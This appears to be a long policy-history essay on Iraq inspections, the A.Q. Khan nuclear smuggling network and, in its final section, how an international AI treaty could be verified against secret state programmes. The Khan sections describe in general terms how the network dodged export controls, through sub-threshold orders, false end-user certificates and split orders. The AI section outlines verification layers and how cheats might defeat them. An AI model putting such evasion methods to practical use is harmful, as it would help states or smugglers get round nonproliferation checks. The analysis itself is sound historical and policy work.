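The Survey Group's account and Braut-Hegghammer's are more compatible than they first appear. She found records from the early 2000s in which Iraqi scientists proposed new weapons work and officials refused because it would violate UN resolutions and risk punishment. The Survey Group likewise thought that Saddam avoided restarting programmes while doing so could jeopardise the lifting of sanctions. The war made it impossible to observe what he would have done once sanctions ended.

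### Whether the inspections succeeded

UNMOVIC concluded that inspections had deterred Iraq from resuming banned work. It cited interviews with Kamel and other senior Iraqis, and the timing of Iraq's missile work. According to UNMOVIC, monitoring had stopped secret missile projects from 1992 and 1993, and Iraq resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were away.

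This overstates the contrast. Iraq kept copying missile-guidance equipment into 1994 despite the monitoring, and in November 1995 inspectors exposed a secret effort to obtain banned gyroscopes. UNMOVIC was also judging a system it was part of. But the Survey Group's findings support the broader claim about missiles. After the inspectors left, Saddam's government authorised designs with ranges well beyond the 150-kilometre limit, including three ballistic missiles meant to reach between 400 and 1,000 kilometres, though none went into production.

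The same comparison offers less evidence that inspections restrained Iraq's other weapons programmes. Iraq did not restart nuclear, chemical or biological work after inspectors left in 1998, which suggests that their presence had not been the main thing preventing it. Sanctions, the threat of bombing and Saddam's hope of escaping them probably mattered too. Inspectors had also destroyed much of the equipment he would have needed, so their work continued to limit him after they left.

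The inspections largely succeeded in disarming Iraq, though the 1991 war, the sanctions and Iraq's own destruction of weapons also contributed. They were much less successful as verification because they could not convince the governments that mattered most. With more time in 2003, inspectors might have resolved some of the open questions, but they could not have established an exact count of what Iraq had destroyed in 1991. The Security Council had never said how much uncertainty it would accept, and the United States had said that even full disarmament might not be enough.

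## How the A.Q. Khan network acquired and sold nuclear technology, 1975–2003

The papers UN inspectors collected from the Iraqi chicken farm in 1995 included an intelligence memo dated 6 October 1990. It recorded an offer from a middleman, who said that Abdul Qadeer Khan, the head of Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory, would sell Iraq a bomb design, help it enrich uranium and obtain supplies from Western Europe through a company in Dubai (Albright and Hinderstein, *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, 2006). Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample, which they later said they never received. Iran, North Korea and Libya did buy from Khan.

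Making highly enriched uranium is the hardest step in building a uranium bomb, because natural uranium contains very little of the lighter kind of atom that a bomb needs. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms move outwards, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in the lighter ones. One centrifuge achieves almost nothing, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands in groups called cascades. The parts must be very precise or the machine will break. A government can therefore save years of research by obtaining a proven design, instructions for making the parts and a list of firms able to make them.

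### From a Dutch laboratory to Pakistan

Khan got all three in the Netherlands. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, the enrichment consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Breivik and Toft (2007), in *The A. Q. Khan network*, found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him there. He had no clearance for Urenco's plant at Almelo, but his employers let him visit it repeatedly. In 1974 they had him translate secret German centrifuge designs, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to the documents.

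India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his help, and was told to stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more. Pakistan began buying centrifuge equipment from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975, probably with information from Khan. He left for Pakistan that December with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). Accounts differ on which designs he took.

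Pakistan had too little industry to make centrifuges from blueprints alone, so it needed the suppliers as well. Two Dutch companies sold it 6,200 unfinished tubes for rotors, the spinning parts of centrifuges. The Dutch government asked them not to, but had no rule that specifically banned the sale. Khan's enrichment plant at Kahuta first enriched uranium in April 1978, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan could make enough for weapons. Pakistan had never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was not violating the treaty, and the IAEA had no right to inspect the plant.

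### From buying to selling

In January 1984, Khan met a senior Libyan official and offered to sell centrifuge technology, his first known offer to another country. Libya declined because it lacked the people and industry to use the technology, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008).

Around the same time, Khan began ordering about twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Breivik and Toft, like Laufer, link these orders to the start of his export business. But *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack, 2012) reports that Pakistani investigators later suspected him of buying too much so that he could keep a share of the money. Both explanations may be correct.

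Pakistan was also replacing its older P-1 centrifuges with P-2s, which left Khan with surplus P-1s to sell. The P-2's steel rotor spins faster than the P-1's aluminium one. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 500 P-1s could enrich enough uranium for about a quarter of a bomb a year, and 10,000 P-2s enough for about ten bombs. By those figures, one P-2 enriches about as much uranium as two P-1s.

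Khan did little to hide what his laboratory could do. From the late 1980s, its scientists published papers containing centrifuge details that Western governments kept secret. At an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000, the laboratory's stand offered a catalogue of "nuclear-related products", and the staff told a reporter that the government had approved the export of everything on offer. Pakistani intelligence later said the brochures were not authentic.

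### How the network filled an order

By the late 1990s customers could order a complete enrichment plant. Khan supplied the knowledge, and businessmen he had known for years found firms to make the equipment.

| Part of the network | What it did | Whether it knew the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues in Pakistan | Supplied designs, instructions, surplus machines and advice | Yes |
| B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai | Placed orders and arranged shipping and payment | Yes |
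| A metal dealer in Singapore | Sold aluminium to a Malaysian workshop | Probably not |
| Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), Malaysia | Made stationary aluminium parts | Its managers said no |
| Tradefin Engineering, South Africa | Built equipment to feed gas into centrifuges and remove it | Its owner admitted that he did |
| Workshops in Turkey | Assembled motors, power supplies and magnets | Unclear |
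| Trading companies in Dubai | Received goods for shipment elsewhere | Unclear |

The Malaysian part of the Libyan order is the best documented, because Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published an account of it. SCOPE, which had about 30 permanent staff, bought 300 tonnes of aluminium in grades not under export control. It machined the metal into 14 types of part and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The staff thought they were working for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant whom Tahir had recommended, took back each drawing when a part was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets.

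The Malaysian police had a reason to play down local responsibility, because the prime minister's son was an owner of SCOPE's parent company. American officials reportedly doubted that SCOPE knew so little. But its ignorance is plausible, because even Malaysian nuclear experts who saw photographs of parts from a shipment Italy seized in October 2003 could not say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The shipment contained more than 25,000 pieces of nine types, none of them a rotor.

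A P-2 has roughly 100 different components, so Libya's order for 10,000 machines required about a million parts. According to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, SCOPE made 15% of Libya's parts, and about half a dozen important workshops shared the work. The metal dealer knew only of an order for aluminium, and a Malaysian customs officer could have seen only metal parts leaving for Dubai. Most of the goods for Libya went through Dubai, whose free zone imposed few meaningful controls. The IAEA eventually traced Libya's P-2 equipment to companies and individuals in 13 countries.

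Many of these exports needed no licence. Governments that sell nuclear equipment agree on which goods to control through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary body. The rules covered complete centrifuges and their major parts, but not the basic components inside them. They also set thresholds for dual-use goods, so a machine tool might need a licence only above a certain level of precision. The network ordered goods that fell just below these thresholds, or in quantities just too small to trigger a check, so a supplier who believed the buyer's story could ship them legally.

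Some of the machine tools that Libya bought were not on the dual-use list but were still good enough to make centrifuge parts, because the network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions. Good instructions can partly make up for less capable machines, so controls on equipment work less well once the instructions have spread.

For other goods, the network used false end-user certificates, documents stating who will use an export and for what purpose. It also chose locations where export controls were easier to avoid. Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no law controlling the parts that SCOPE made. Turkey and South Africa were members, so companies there could buy from other members with hardly any checks on how they would use the goods.

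Tahir told the police that Iran paid about $3 million in cash for two containers of used centrifuges, and that the money arrived in two briefcases and went to a Dubai apartment where Khan stayed. American officials put Khan's earnings from Libya at $100 million. Pakistani investigators had earlier found $8 million in his bank accounts, but they looked before most of the Libyan deliveries, and he had partners and suppliers to pay. Published figures for the SCOPE contract also differ. Laufer gives $13 million, but the police report gives 13 million Malaysian ringgit, then worth about $3.4 million. The higher figure probably comes from confusing the two currencies.

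### What Iran received

Iran was the first known buyer. According to the IAEA (2006), a handwritten page from 1987 records an offer of a dismantled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. Iran says it took only some parts of two dismantled centrifuges and their drawings. It also received 15 pages, which it says it never requested, on making uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape used in bombs. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007) found Iran's account of the centrifuge purchase consistent with the agency's other evidence, but the agency was still investigating the document on uranium metal.

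A larger delivery followed between 1994 and 1996, including parts for about 500 P-1s. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of these goods. Iran complained about their quality, and in 1996 the network gave it a full set of P-2 drawings as compensation. Laufer also reports shipments of P-2 components, but the IAEA later found no credible evidence that Iran had acquired any in this period. Iran says the network initiated this deal in 1993. Members of the network gave a different account, and the IAEA could not establish who was right.

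Even with the network's help, Iran took until the end of the 1990s to test P-1 centrifuges successfully. Albright and Hinderstein think it probably could not have developed centrifuges without the network. The delay is compatible with that view, because Iran had to learn to make and run machines that others had designed.

### North Korea and the unknown customer

Much less is known about North Korea, because it has denied buying anything from Khan and the IAEA has not been able to investigate there as it did in Libya. Khan admitted supplying centrifuges, drawings and uranium gas. He later said he had helped provide four P-2 centrifuges, while an American intelligence source spoke of components for about 2,000 of the older P-1s. Most accounts date the main transfers to the late 1990s, but Khan reportedly told a general that he had also supplied North Korea in the 1980s.

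In November 2010, North Korea showed the American metallurgist Siegfried Hecker a hall with more than 1,000 centrifuges. He thought their size, shape and stated efficiency were close to those of Pakistan's P-2, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *A.Q. Kahn claims Pakistan military sold nuclear technology to the DPRK*, which reprints a *Washington Post* investigation. This is good evidence that Pakistani designs reached North Korea, but it does not show how many machines Khan sent or who approved the sale.

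The network may have had another buyer. Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's investigation, told Pollack that the network's records listed shipments nobody could find, and that its members spoke of a "fourth customer". Investigators considered Syria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and others without finding solid evidence of a sale. Pollack suggests India, Pakistan's enemy, because its centrifuges resemble Pakistan's. The resemblance warrants investigation but is not evidence of a sale.

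### What Libya bought and what it could run

Libya reconsidered Khan's offer in 1989 and agreed to buy P-1 technology in 1991. It received some drawings and components that January, but UN sanctions in 1992 stopped delivery of the rest, much of which stayed in storage in Dubai. Some of these goods later went to Iran. Libya contacted the network again in 1995 and eventually ordered almost everything needed for a bomb programme.

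| Item | Ordered or discussed | Received by the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | A small number for a pilot plant | 20 assembled machines and parts for 200 more |
| P-2 centrifuges | 5,000, later raised to 10,000 | Two sample machines and many parts, but no rotating parts for the main order |
| Uranium gas | 20 tonnes discussed | About 2 tonnes |
| Workshop for making centrifuge parts | A complete workshop | Much of the equipment, mainly from Europe |
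| System for feeding gas to 1,000 centrifuges | One system | Nothing |
| Bomb design | A design with manufacturing instructions | Nearly all the drawings |

Libya received the assembled P-1s in 1997 but did not successfully test one until October 2000. It then began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. Libya says it never put uranium into any of them. One of the two sample P-2s could not be used for enrichment because it lacked the coating that protects the metal from the gas.

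Dividing the work among many firms had hidden the network's purpose, but a failure at one workshop could delay the whole order. Tradefin failed to make the steel rotors for the P-2s, so Libya could not assemble a single working machine from the parts it received. The gas-handling system never left South Africa. In September 2004 police found it at a factory outside Johannesburg, packed in 11 freight containers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

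Albright and Hinderstein thought in 2005 that Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. That seems optimistic. Libya had no reliable source of rotors, could not make its own uranium gas, and had spent three years getting one simpler machine to work. But the network had promised continuing technical help and was training Libyan staff, so success was possible.

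Libya received the bomb design in late 2001 or early 2002 and later handed it to inspectors, reportedly in two plastic bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. The papers included 95 to 97% of the drawings for a warhead of about 500 kilograms that China appears to have tested in 1966. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) reports that investigators traced the design to China's help for Pakistan in the early 1980s. The warhead was too large for Libya's missiles but would have fitted some Iranian and North Korean ones. Libya said it had done no work on the design. The IAEA found no sign that it had, and judged that Libya could not have made the components.

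The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive material, including bomb designs, existed in electronic form. Nobody could establish how many copies there were, so removing the papers from Libya did not recover the information. Some members of the network also had weapons documents more recent than one found in Iran.

Even after Libya gave up its programme and promised full disclosure, its declaration was incomplete. It told the IAEA that it had turned to centrifuges with Khan's help in 1995. It described earlier meetings, in 1984 and 1989–91, only after members of the network revealed them in 2007. Libya may have had little to gain from hiding these meetings, since it had already admitted much worse, and it said that many of the records had been lost during reorganisations. For much of this history the IAEA could conclude only that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with its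 findings, a phrase the agency uses when it has too little information to confirm an account but nothing credible that contradicts it.

### Whether Khan acted alone

People often describe the Khan network as a non-state group. Pakistan's government has good reason to encourage this view, since the view puts the blame for the sales on one dishonest scientist. On 4 February 2004 Khan said on television that he was solely responsible, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The ISI, Pakistan's main intelligence service, reported that the government had investigated the affair thoroughly. The government kept foreign investigators away from Khan and let the IAEA submit only written questions.

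Some evidence suggests that Khan hid his business from his superiors. He could spend the laboratory's money as he liked, and its cargo passed through customs without inspection. According to Albright, he had Libya's P-2s made abroad because people would have noticed 10,000 of them being made in the laboratory's workshops. That precaution makes sense only if somebody in Pakistan might have objected. The Libyan deliveries continued after Musharraf removed him from the laboratory in March 2001, so by then the network could work without his official position.

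The earlier sales are harder to explain in this way. The military guarded the laboratory, and used centrifuges would be hard to remove unnoticed. Two former American officials say that the army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, told them in 1990 and 1991 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Iran or had an understanding to do so. Beg has called the 1990 account a lie. He later acknowledged that Khan had told him about a shipment of used centrifuges to Iran, but said Khan had assured him they were outdated. By that account, the head of the army knew of at least one transfer. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister for part of this period, said that she had banned nuclear exports and that the military must have known about the sales. The army had refused to let her visit the laboratory during her first term, so the military might have approved a sale without the elected government's knowledge.

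North Korea was probably the customer with the most official support, because Pakistan's government was buying North Korean missiles through Khan's laboratory. Pakistan said publicly that it had developed its missile itself, but Breivik and Toft note that outsiders assume it is a North Korean model. Khan released a letter dated July 1998, apparently from a senior North Korean official, which says that one Pakistani officer had received $3 million and another had received half a million dollars and jewellery, and asks Khan to hand over "the agreed documents, components". Both officers say the letter is a fake, and Pakistani officials say they found no trace of the money in the first officer's accounts. American officials thought the signature looked authentic and the contents fitted what they knew, and Heinonen said the letter resembled other North Korean letters he had seen. It may well be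 real, but Khan released it when he wanted to share the blame.

His own statements are poor evidence, because he changed them to suit his situation:

- In December 2003, expecting arrest, he wrote to his wife that the generals had used him and now wanted a scapegoat.
- In February 2004 he said on television that he had acted without authority but "in good faith".
- In a written statement published by Fox News in *New A.Q. Khan documents suggest Pakistan spread nuclear weapon technology*, he said that the transfers were mainly meant to maintain friendships with countries that had helped Pakistan.
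- In 2008 he called his confession false, according to Truthdig's *A.Q. Khan Takes Back Nuclear Confession*.
- In an interview for Henderson (2012), in *A.Q. Khan Speaks to Foreign Policy*, he said that he had followed government orders.

Some of Khan's claims also fail when outsiders check them. He wrote that the Russians had given North Korea 200 kilograms of plutonium in the mid-1950s. Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011) compared this claim with Soviet production figures and found that 200 kilograms would have been about two-thirds of the plutonium the Soviet Union separated in 1955. The story would have suited Khan, because his own sales mattered less if North Korea already had the bomb.

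In *A letter written by A.Q. Khan to his wife*, Khan claims that Pakistan built a centrifuge plant in China and sent 135 planeloads of equipment for it. If this is true, the government itself had taken part in a very large nuclear export, and Khan's later sales were less of a departure from its practice than it claimed.

The evidence best fits a mixture of private and official activity, in proportions that probably varied by customer. Senior officers probably approved or knew of the sales to North Korea and at least some of those to Iran, although no public document proves who authorised them. The Libyan order looks much more like a private business, run from Dubai for profit. But even that business depended on designs and experience Khan had acquired while running a state laboratory, and all of the network's confirmed customers were governments.

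Khan died in October 2021. Henderson (2021), in *What AQ Khan's Diaries Tell About Pakistan's Drive for a Nuclear Bomb*, reports reading more than 40 years of diaries that Khan began in 1976. They may contain details that he had no reason to invent at the time, but they are his own account, and Pakistan has not opened the official records that could confirm it.

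## Why the Khan network lasted so long, and what changed after its exposure

Khan made his first known offer of centrifuge technology to another country in January 1984, and his network was still shipping parts in October 2003. It may have lasted that long because outsiders did not see the trade, because intelligence services saw it and waited to learn more, or because governments wanted Pakistan's help with something else. There is evidence for all three explanations, but it comes mostly from different years.

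### Clues that few people connected

James Lawler, a former CIA officer who led operations against the network, said "We were very slow" in an interview reported in The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network*. American intelligence knew that Khan was buying equipment for Pakistan but did not imagine that he would start selling it. Lawler said the scale of the sales became clear only in the 1990s, when analysts compared purchases on different continents. He blamed the delay on limited resources and the competing crises of the Cold War.

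Ignorance explains only part of the delay, because Western agencies and UN inspectors had clues in the 1990s. According to Albright and Hinderstein, Western agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme, but did little about it. In 1995 UN inspectors found the memo recording Khan's offer to Iraq. Both clues had less alarming explanations, since help for Iran might have been a single favour between governments, and Iraq said it had received nothing. British intelligence picked up occasional signs of sales in the 1990s, but realised only in early 2000 that Khan was at the centre of an international network.

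### Pakistan's value as an ally

In 1979 the United States suspended aid to Pakistan after discovering the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Pakistan then became the channel for American aid to Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and in 1981 the Reagan administration worked with Congress to waive the relevant law for five years.

The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) contains declassified papers on a later test of this policy. In July 1987, US authorities arrested Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium, a metal used in nuclear bombs, and a very strong steel used in centrifuges. By law, the United States had to cut off aid to a government whose agents illegally sought American materials for a bomb. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms-control agency, wanted to apply the law. The State Department objected that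 cutting off aid could weaken President Reagan's position in talks with the Soviet Union about Afghanistan. A court convicted Pervez, but Reagan continued the aid.

Inam ul-Haq, an important figure in Khan's buying network, had slipped out of the country just before the arrest. Some journalists have alleged that American diplomats warned Pakistan. A senior State Department official told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, that the department had alerted his government to an urgent "issue", but the papers do not show what the alerts contained.

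These papers concern what Pakistan bought, so they do not show that Washington knew about Khan's sales, which began with Iran that same year. According to other papers at the National Security Archive, Reagan told Zia in December 1982 that Pakistan must not transfer nuclear-device technology, so American leaders had at least considered the danger. Tolerating Pakistan's purchases also had a lasting effect, because Khan later sold through many of the channels he had built for buying.

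The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1990, soon after Soviet troops left Afghanistan, according to Dawn's *US found Zia-ul-Haq most patriotic liar on nukes, reveal declassified memos*. The timing suggests that the war had been a major reason for not cutting it off earlier. After 2001 the United States needed Pakistan again, this time against al-Qaeda.

### Watching instead of stopping

Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands to leave Khan alone so that it could follow him and learn more. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) dates the requests to 1975 and 1986. Lubbers was economics minister in 1975 and prime minister in 1986, so he could have known about them. But he was speaking long afterwards, and his account shifted blame for a Dutch failure to Washington. The US State Department declined to comment.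 A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but he won on appeal because of procedural errors, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*.

The evidence that the two governments deliberately waited is much stronger from 2000 onwards. By April 2000, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government, had linked Khan to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By July 2002 it considered his network central to Libya's nuclear weapons programme. The two governments still held back, because their agencies wanted to find the rest of the network and learn what other countries were buying.

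George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, argued in his memoir that acting on the first evidence would have removed only the top of the network, "allowing it to regenerate and grow again". Tobey, a former White House official, quotes this defence in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017) and adds that the CIA watched Khan so closely that he could pose little danger.

The dates do not support that claim. Libya received the bomb design in late 2001 or early 2002, while both services were watching. In July 2002 the British government still feared only that Khan might help customers build warheads. Waiting did give the services the names of factories, banks and shipping companies, which they used to break up the network. But seizing machines later could not undo the delivery of a design that people had already copied.

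### Inside the network

Lawler began planning operations against nuclear suppliers in 1994. The CIA set up companies that looked like ordinary sellers of sensitive equipment, waited for smugglers to approach them, and supplied sabotaged goods. No more than ten people at headquarters worked on this full-time. The CIA also penetrated SCOPE, the Malaysian workshop that was making parts for Libya.

In August 2003, workers in Malaysia loaded five containers of centrifuge parts onto a ship. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, quoting the *New York Times*, reports that American satellites followed the cargo to Dubai, where somebody relabelled it "used machinery". The cargo then left for Libya on the BBC China, a German-owned ship.

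Stopping the ship would warn Khan, so President George W. Bush first arranged for Tenet to meet Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in New York in late September. Tenet showed him Pakistani centrifuge blueprints and said that Khan had sold them. He presented the sales as a betrayal of Pakistan because an appeal to non-proliferation would have been less persuasive in Pakistan.

Dawn's *Tenet showed nuclear blueprints to Musharraf* (2007), a summary of Tenet's memoir, reports that Musharraf showed no emotion and said, "Thank you, George, I will take care of this". Lawler instead says that Musharraf swore he would kill Khan. Tenet wrote that he and Musharraf were alone, so Lawler's version must be second-hand.

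The BBC China made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on 3 October, or 4 October according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023). Officials gave the captain the numbers of the five containers to unload, and American military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse. Lawler recalled "hundreds of thousands" of components, but the Malaysian police counted just over 25,000 pieces. The Americans and their allies missed centrifuge parts from Turkey that were also on board. These parts reached Libya, which later handed them over.

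The officials who describe these operations had reasons to present them as a triumph. Tenet described the penetration of the network in a public speech about Iraq's weapons in February 2004, when the CIA badly needed a success. The UK Government, replying to an official review of its intelligence, quoted the verdict that four cases, including Khan's, were "to a greater or lesser extent success stories". Lawler now writes spy novels and may benefit from a dramatic account. But the seized parts, the Malaysian police inquiry and the equipment in Libya all support the officials' central claims.

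### Libya's renunciation and Khan's confession

Libya had approached British intelligence about its weapons programmes in March 2003, seven months before the seizure. It wanted better relations with the West, but it kept importing centrifuge parts during the talks. When a British officer confronted the Libyans with the shipment on 7 October, they said the people who arranged it had not known about the talks.

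Libyan officials then agreed to admit British and American experts, who visited later that month and left convinced that Libya was still hiding things. After the agencies presented more evidence in November, the officials admitted during a second visit in December that Libya had a nuclear weapons programme and had received bomb-design material from Khan. Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its banned weapons.

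Lawler says the seizure forced Libya's admission. Tobey's chronology suggests that it hastened a decision Libya was already considering, mainly by making a partial confession harder to sustain. Tobey also credits Libya's wish for foreign investment and the capture of Saddam Hussein a few days before the announcement. Libya still did not disclose everything. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the interim government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared.

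Libya's disclosures put pressure on Pakistan, where most people regarded Khan as a national hero. Early in 2004, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told Musharraf that the United States would make its information public within weeks. Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* reports that Khan confessed on television on 4 February and that Musharraf pardoned him on condition that he help Pakistani investigators. Khan stayed under house arrest. The arrangement stopped his business and spared the Pakistani government a trial at which he might have named the officers who knew about the business.

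### Why treaty inspections missed the trade

IAEA inspectors check nuclear material that states declare, but the network mostly moved parts, drawings and advice between states. They had no right to enter Khan's laboratory and no reason to visit a machine shop in Malaysia.

The Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access in states that accept it, would have helped only a little. It requires states to report exports of specifically nuclear equipment, but a government that believed a smuggler's cover story would not know it had anything to report. Albright and Hinderstein therefore proposed that states also report trade in sensitive dual-use goods, which companies often export under licence even when the buyer has lied about what the goods are for. The IAEA could then compare what several countries had sold to the same buyer. The proposal would not address knowledge that a person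 carried across a border.

Inspectors did detect the trade in a country that had received the technology. In the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), the journalist Gordon Corera describes their first visit to Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in 2003, when they recognised that Khan had passed on the designs he had stolen from Urenco. This was valuable evidence, but it came about 16 years after Iran received its first drawings.

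### New rules for exports and shipping

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to criminalize trafficking in weapons of mass destruction by private individuals and groups, secure related materials, and enforce effective export controls. This filled a gap, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group was voluntary and Malaysia was not a member.

A government can pass such a law without the staff to enforce it. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group when companies there worked for Khan. In 2005 Albright and Hinderstein expected countries to enforce the resolution unevenly, and thought some developing countries would resent obligations they had not negotiated.

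In May 2004 the suppliers also agreed that every member should adopt a "catch-all" control, which lets a government refuse an unlisted export if it might be for a nuclear weapons programme. This addressed Khan's practice of ordering goods just below the controlled specifications. The control works only if an official or a supplier becomes suspicious, and at that time members told one another about the exports they had refused but not those they had approved.

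The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the Bush administration launched before the BBC China sailed, deals with goods already in transit. It is voluntary and has no organisation of its own. Governments agree in advance who can authorise a search, whom to contact and which laws to use, and then practise together. Tobey writes that American officials had often tracked illicit cargoes but failed to stop them because diplomacy was slower than the shipments.

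Officials disagreed about whether the initiative deserved credit for the seizure. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, cited the seizure as proof of the initiative's worth. Tenet wrote that the initiative had "almost nothing to do" with catching the ship, while Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who negotiated with Libya, said it was the reason the ship could be brought into port. Tobey argues persuasively for a position between these, that the allies would almost certainly have stopped the ship anyway but earlier commitments by Germany and Italy made it easier. The missed Turkish parts show how much the initiative depends on knowing what to look for.

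Pakistan passed a new export law in September 2004. Offenders face up to 14 years in prison, the loss of their property and a fine of 5 million rupees, then about $86,500. The law also created a licensing and oversight board and required exporters to keep records. Earlier rules had exempted agencies under the defence ministry, but hardly anyone supervised Khan, and Lin found no sign that he had relied on such loopholes. Preventing another such case therefore depends less on the law's wording than on whether officials would enforce it against somebody equally powerful. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan’s Nuclear Weapons* reports further efforts to improve export controls and monitor nuclear staff, which are more relevant to that problem.

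It is hard to tell how much these measures achieved together. RUSI noted in 2023 that no network quite like Khan's had appeared in the previous two decades. This is encouraging, but Khan's own business ran for nearly that long before it was publicly exposed. Iran and North Korea also kept buying from ordinary suppliers through their own illicit channels, so they had less need for a dealer who could supply everything. Export controls can still make a programme slower and more expensive. Even the weaker controls before 2004 pushed Libya towards poor suppliers, including the South African firm that failed to make its rotors.

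### What investigators could not recover

American aircraft and ships removed Libya's centrifuges, uranium gas and special steel in early 2004, but nobody could recover every copy of the network's digital designs. Albright and Hinderstein warned that the centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals could become the core of a future network.

According to Pakistan's ISI, Khan's staff kept sets of the drawings in a rented flat in Dubai so that they did not have to carry them to every meeting with suppliers. The collection included drawings of a nuclear device and Khan's own notes. The ISI said the middlemen who looked after the flat must have copied everything for Libya. The agency had an interest in blaming careless storage and foreign middlemen, but its account fits the nearly complete set of warhead drawings that Libya handed over.

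Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, points out that nuclear programmes depend not only on designs but also on skills that scientists acquire through experience and cannot always pass on in writing. Libya never acquired those skills, but Iran did, and it has since developed at least ten centrifuge models of its own. Arresting the people who supplied the first drawings could not take away the experience Iran's engineers had gained.

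The courts did little to discourage others. Khan never stood trial in Pakistan, and the new law did not apply to past offences. By early 2005 Pakistan had prosecuted none of the other people it had detained. *The Unmaking of a Nuclear Smuggler* (Hibbs, 2006) reports that Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman, had worked with the network for more than 25 years before a court convicted him in 2005. Prosecutors in other countries sometimes did not know what foreign investigators had already learned about those countries' citizens.

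Nobody has identified the "fourth customer" that members of the network mentioned. Khan visited 18 countries between 1997 and 2003, including Afghanistan, which raised suspicions that he or his associates had offered help to al-Qaeda, though a visit is weak evidence of a sale. Records might have settled the question, but news of the BBC China seizure seems to have prompted some members to destroy evidence. Arms Control Wonk quotes a text message between two of the accused middlemen after Libya's admission: "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all."

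## Secret state programmes under an AI treaty: what carries over and what does not

The Soviet Union and Iraq each joined a treaty and secretly broke it. A government that joined an AI treaty might do the same, and researchers have studied the history of arms control to judge whether anyone would notice. Most want far more verification than the Biological Weapons Convention provides, but they disagree about which parts of that history apply to AI.

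### What the proposals take for granted

Baker, who looked mainly at nuclear treaties, found grounds for "qualified optimism". Inspections of AI data centres would risk exposing secrets, cost money and lack legal precedent, but governments had accepted comparable problems in nuclear treaties that worked. For example, they let inspectors and video cameras near centrifuges whose designs were secret. Baker's optimism depends on engineers inventing ways to check AI chips without exposing the data on them, and on governments setting up a limited system early that they could strengthen quickly.

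Iraq is the main warning in Baker's account. The negotiators who designed nuclear safeguards reportedly assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plants, that most countries could not build everything a bomb programme needed, and that governments would never accept wider access for inspectors. Iraq proved the first assumption wrong, and the other two became less true over time. AI negotiators will have to make similar guesses about a technology that changes much faster.

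*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international agreements and concluded that the Biological Weapons Convention failed to detect Biopreparat, the Soviet programme, because it had no robust verification and relied on governments' own reports. This is true, but ordinary inspections might have missed the programme too, as the inconclusive Western visits of 1991 suggest. An AI treaty could therefore include all the routine inspections that the convention lacked and still fail to detect a similar programme.

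Later papers focus on how the checks would work. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a well-resourced government, which is the right test given the Soviet case. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and proposed six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work.

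If each of the six layers independently had an even chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it about 98% of the time. But a small, loyal staff could defeat all three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues also expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. A treaty signed before then might have little more than one effective layer.

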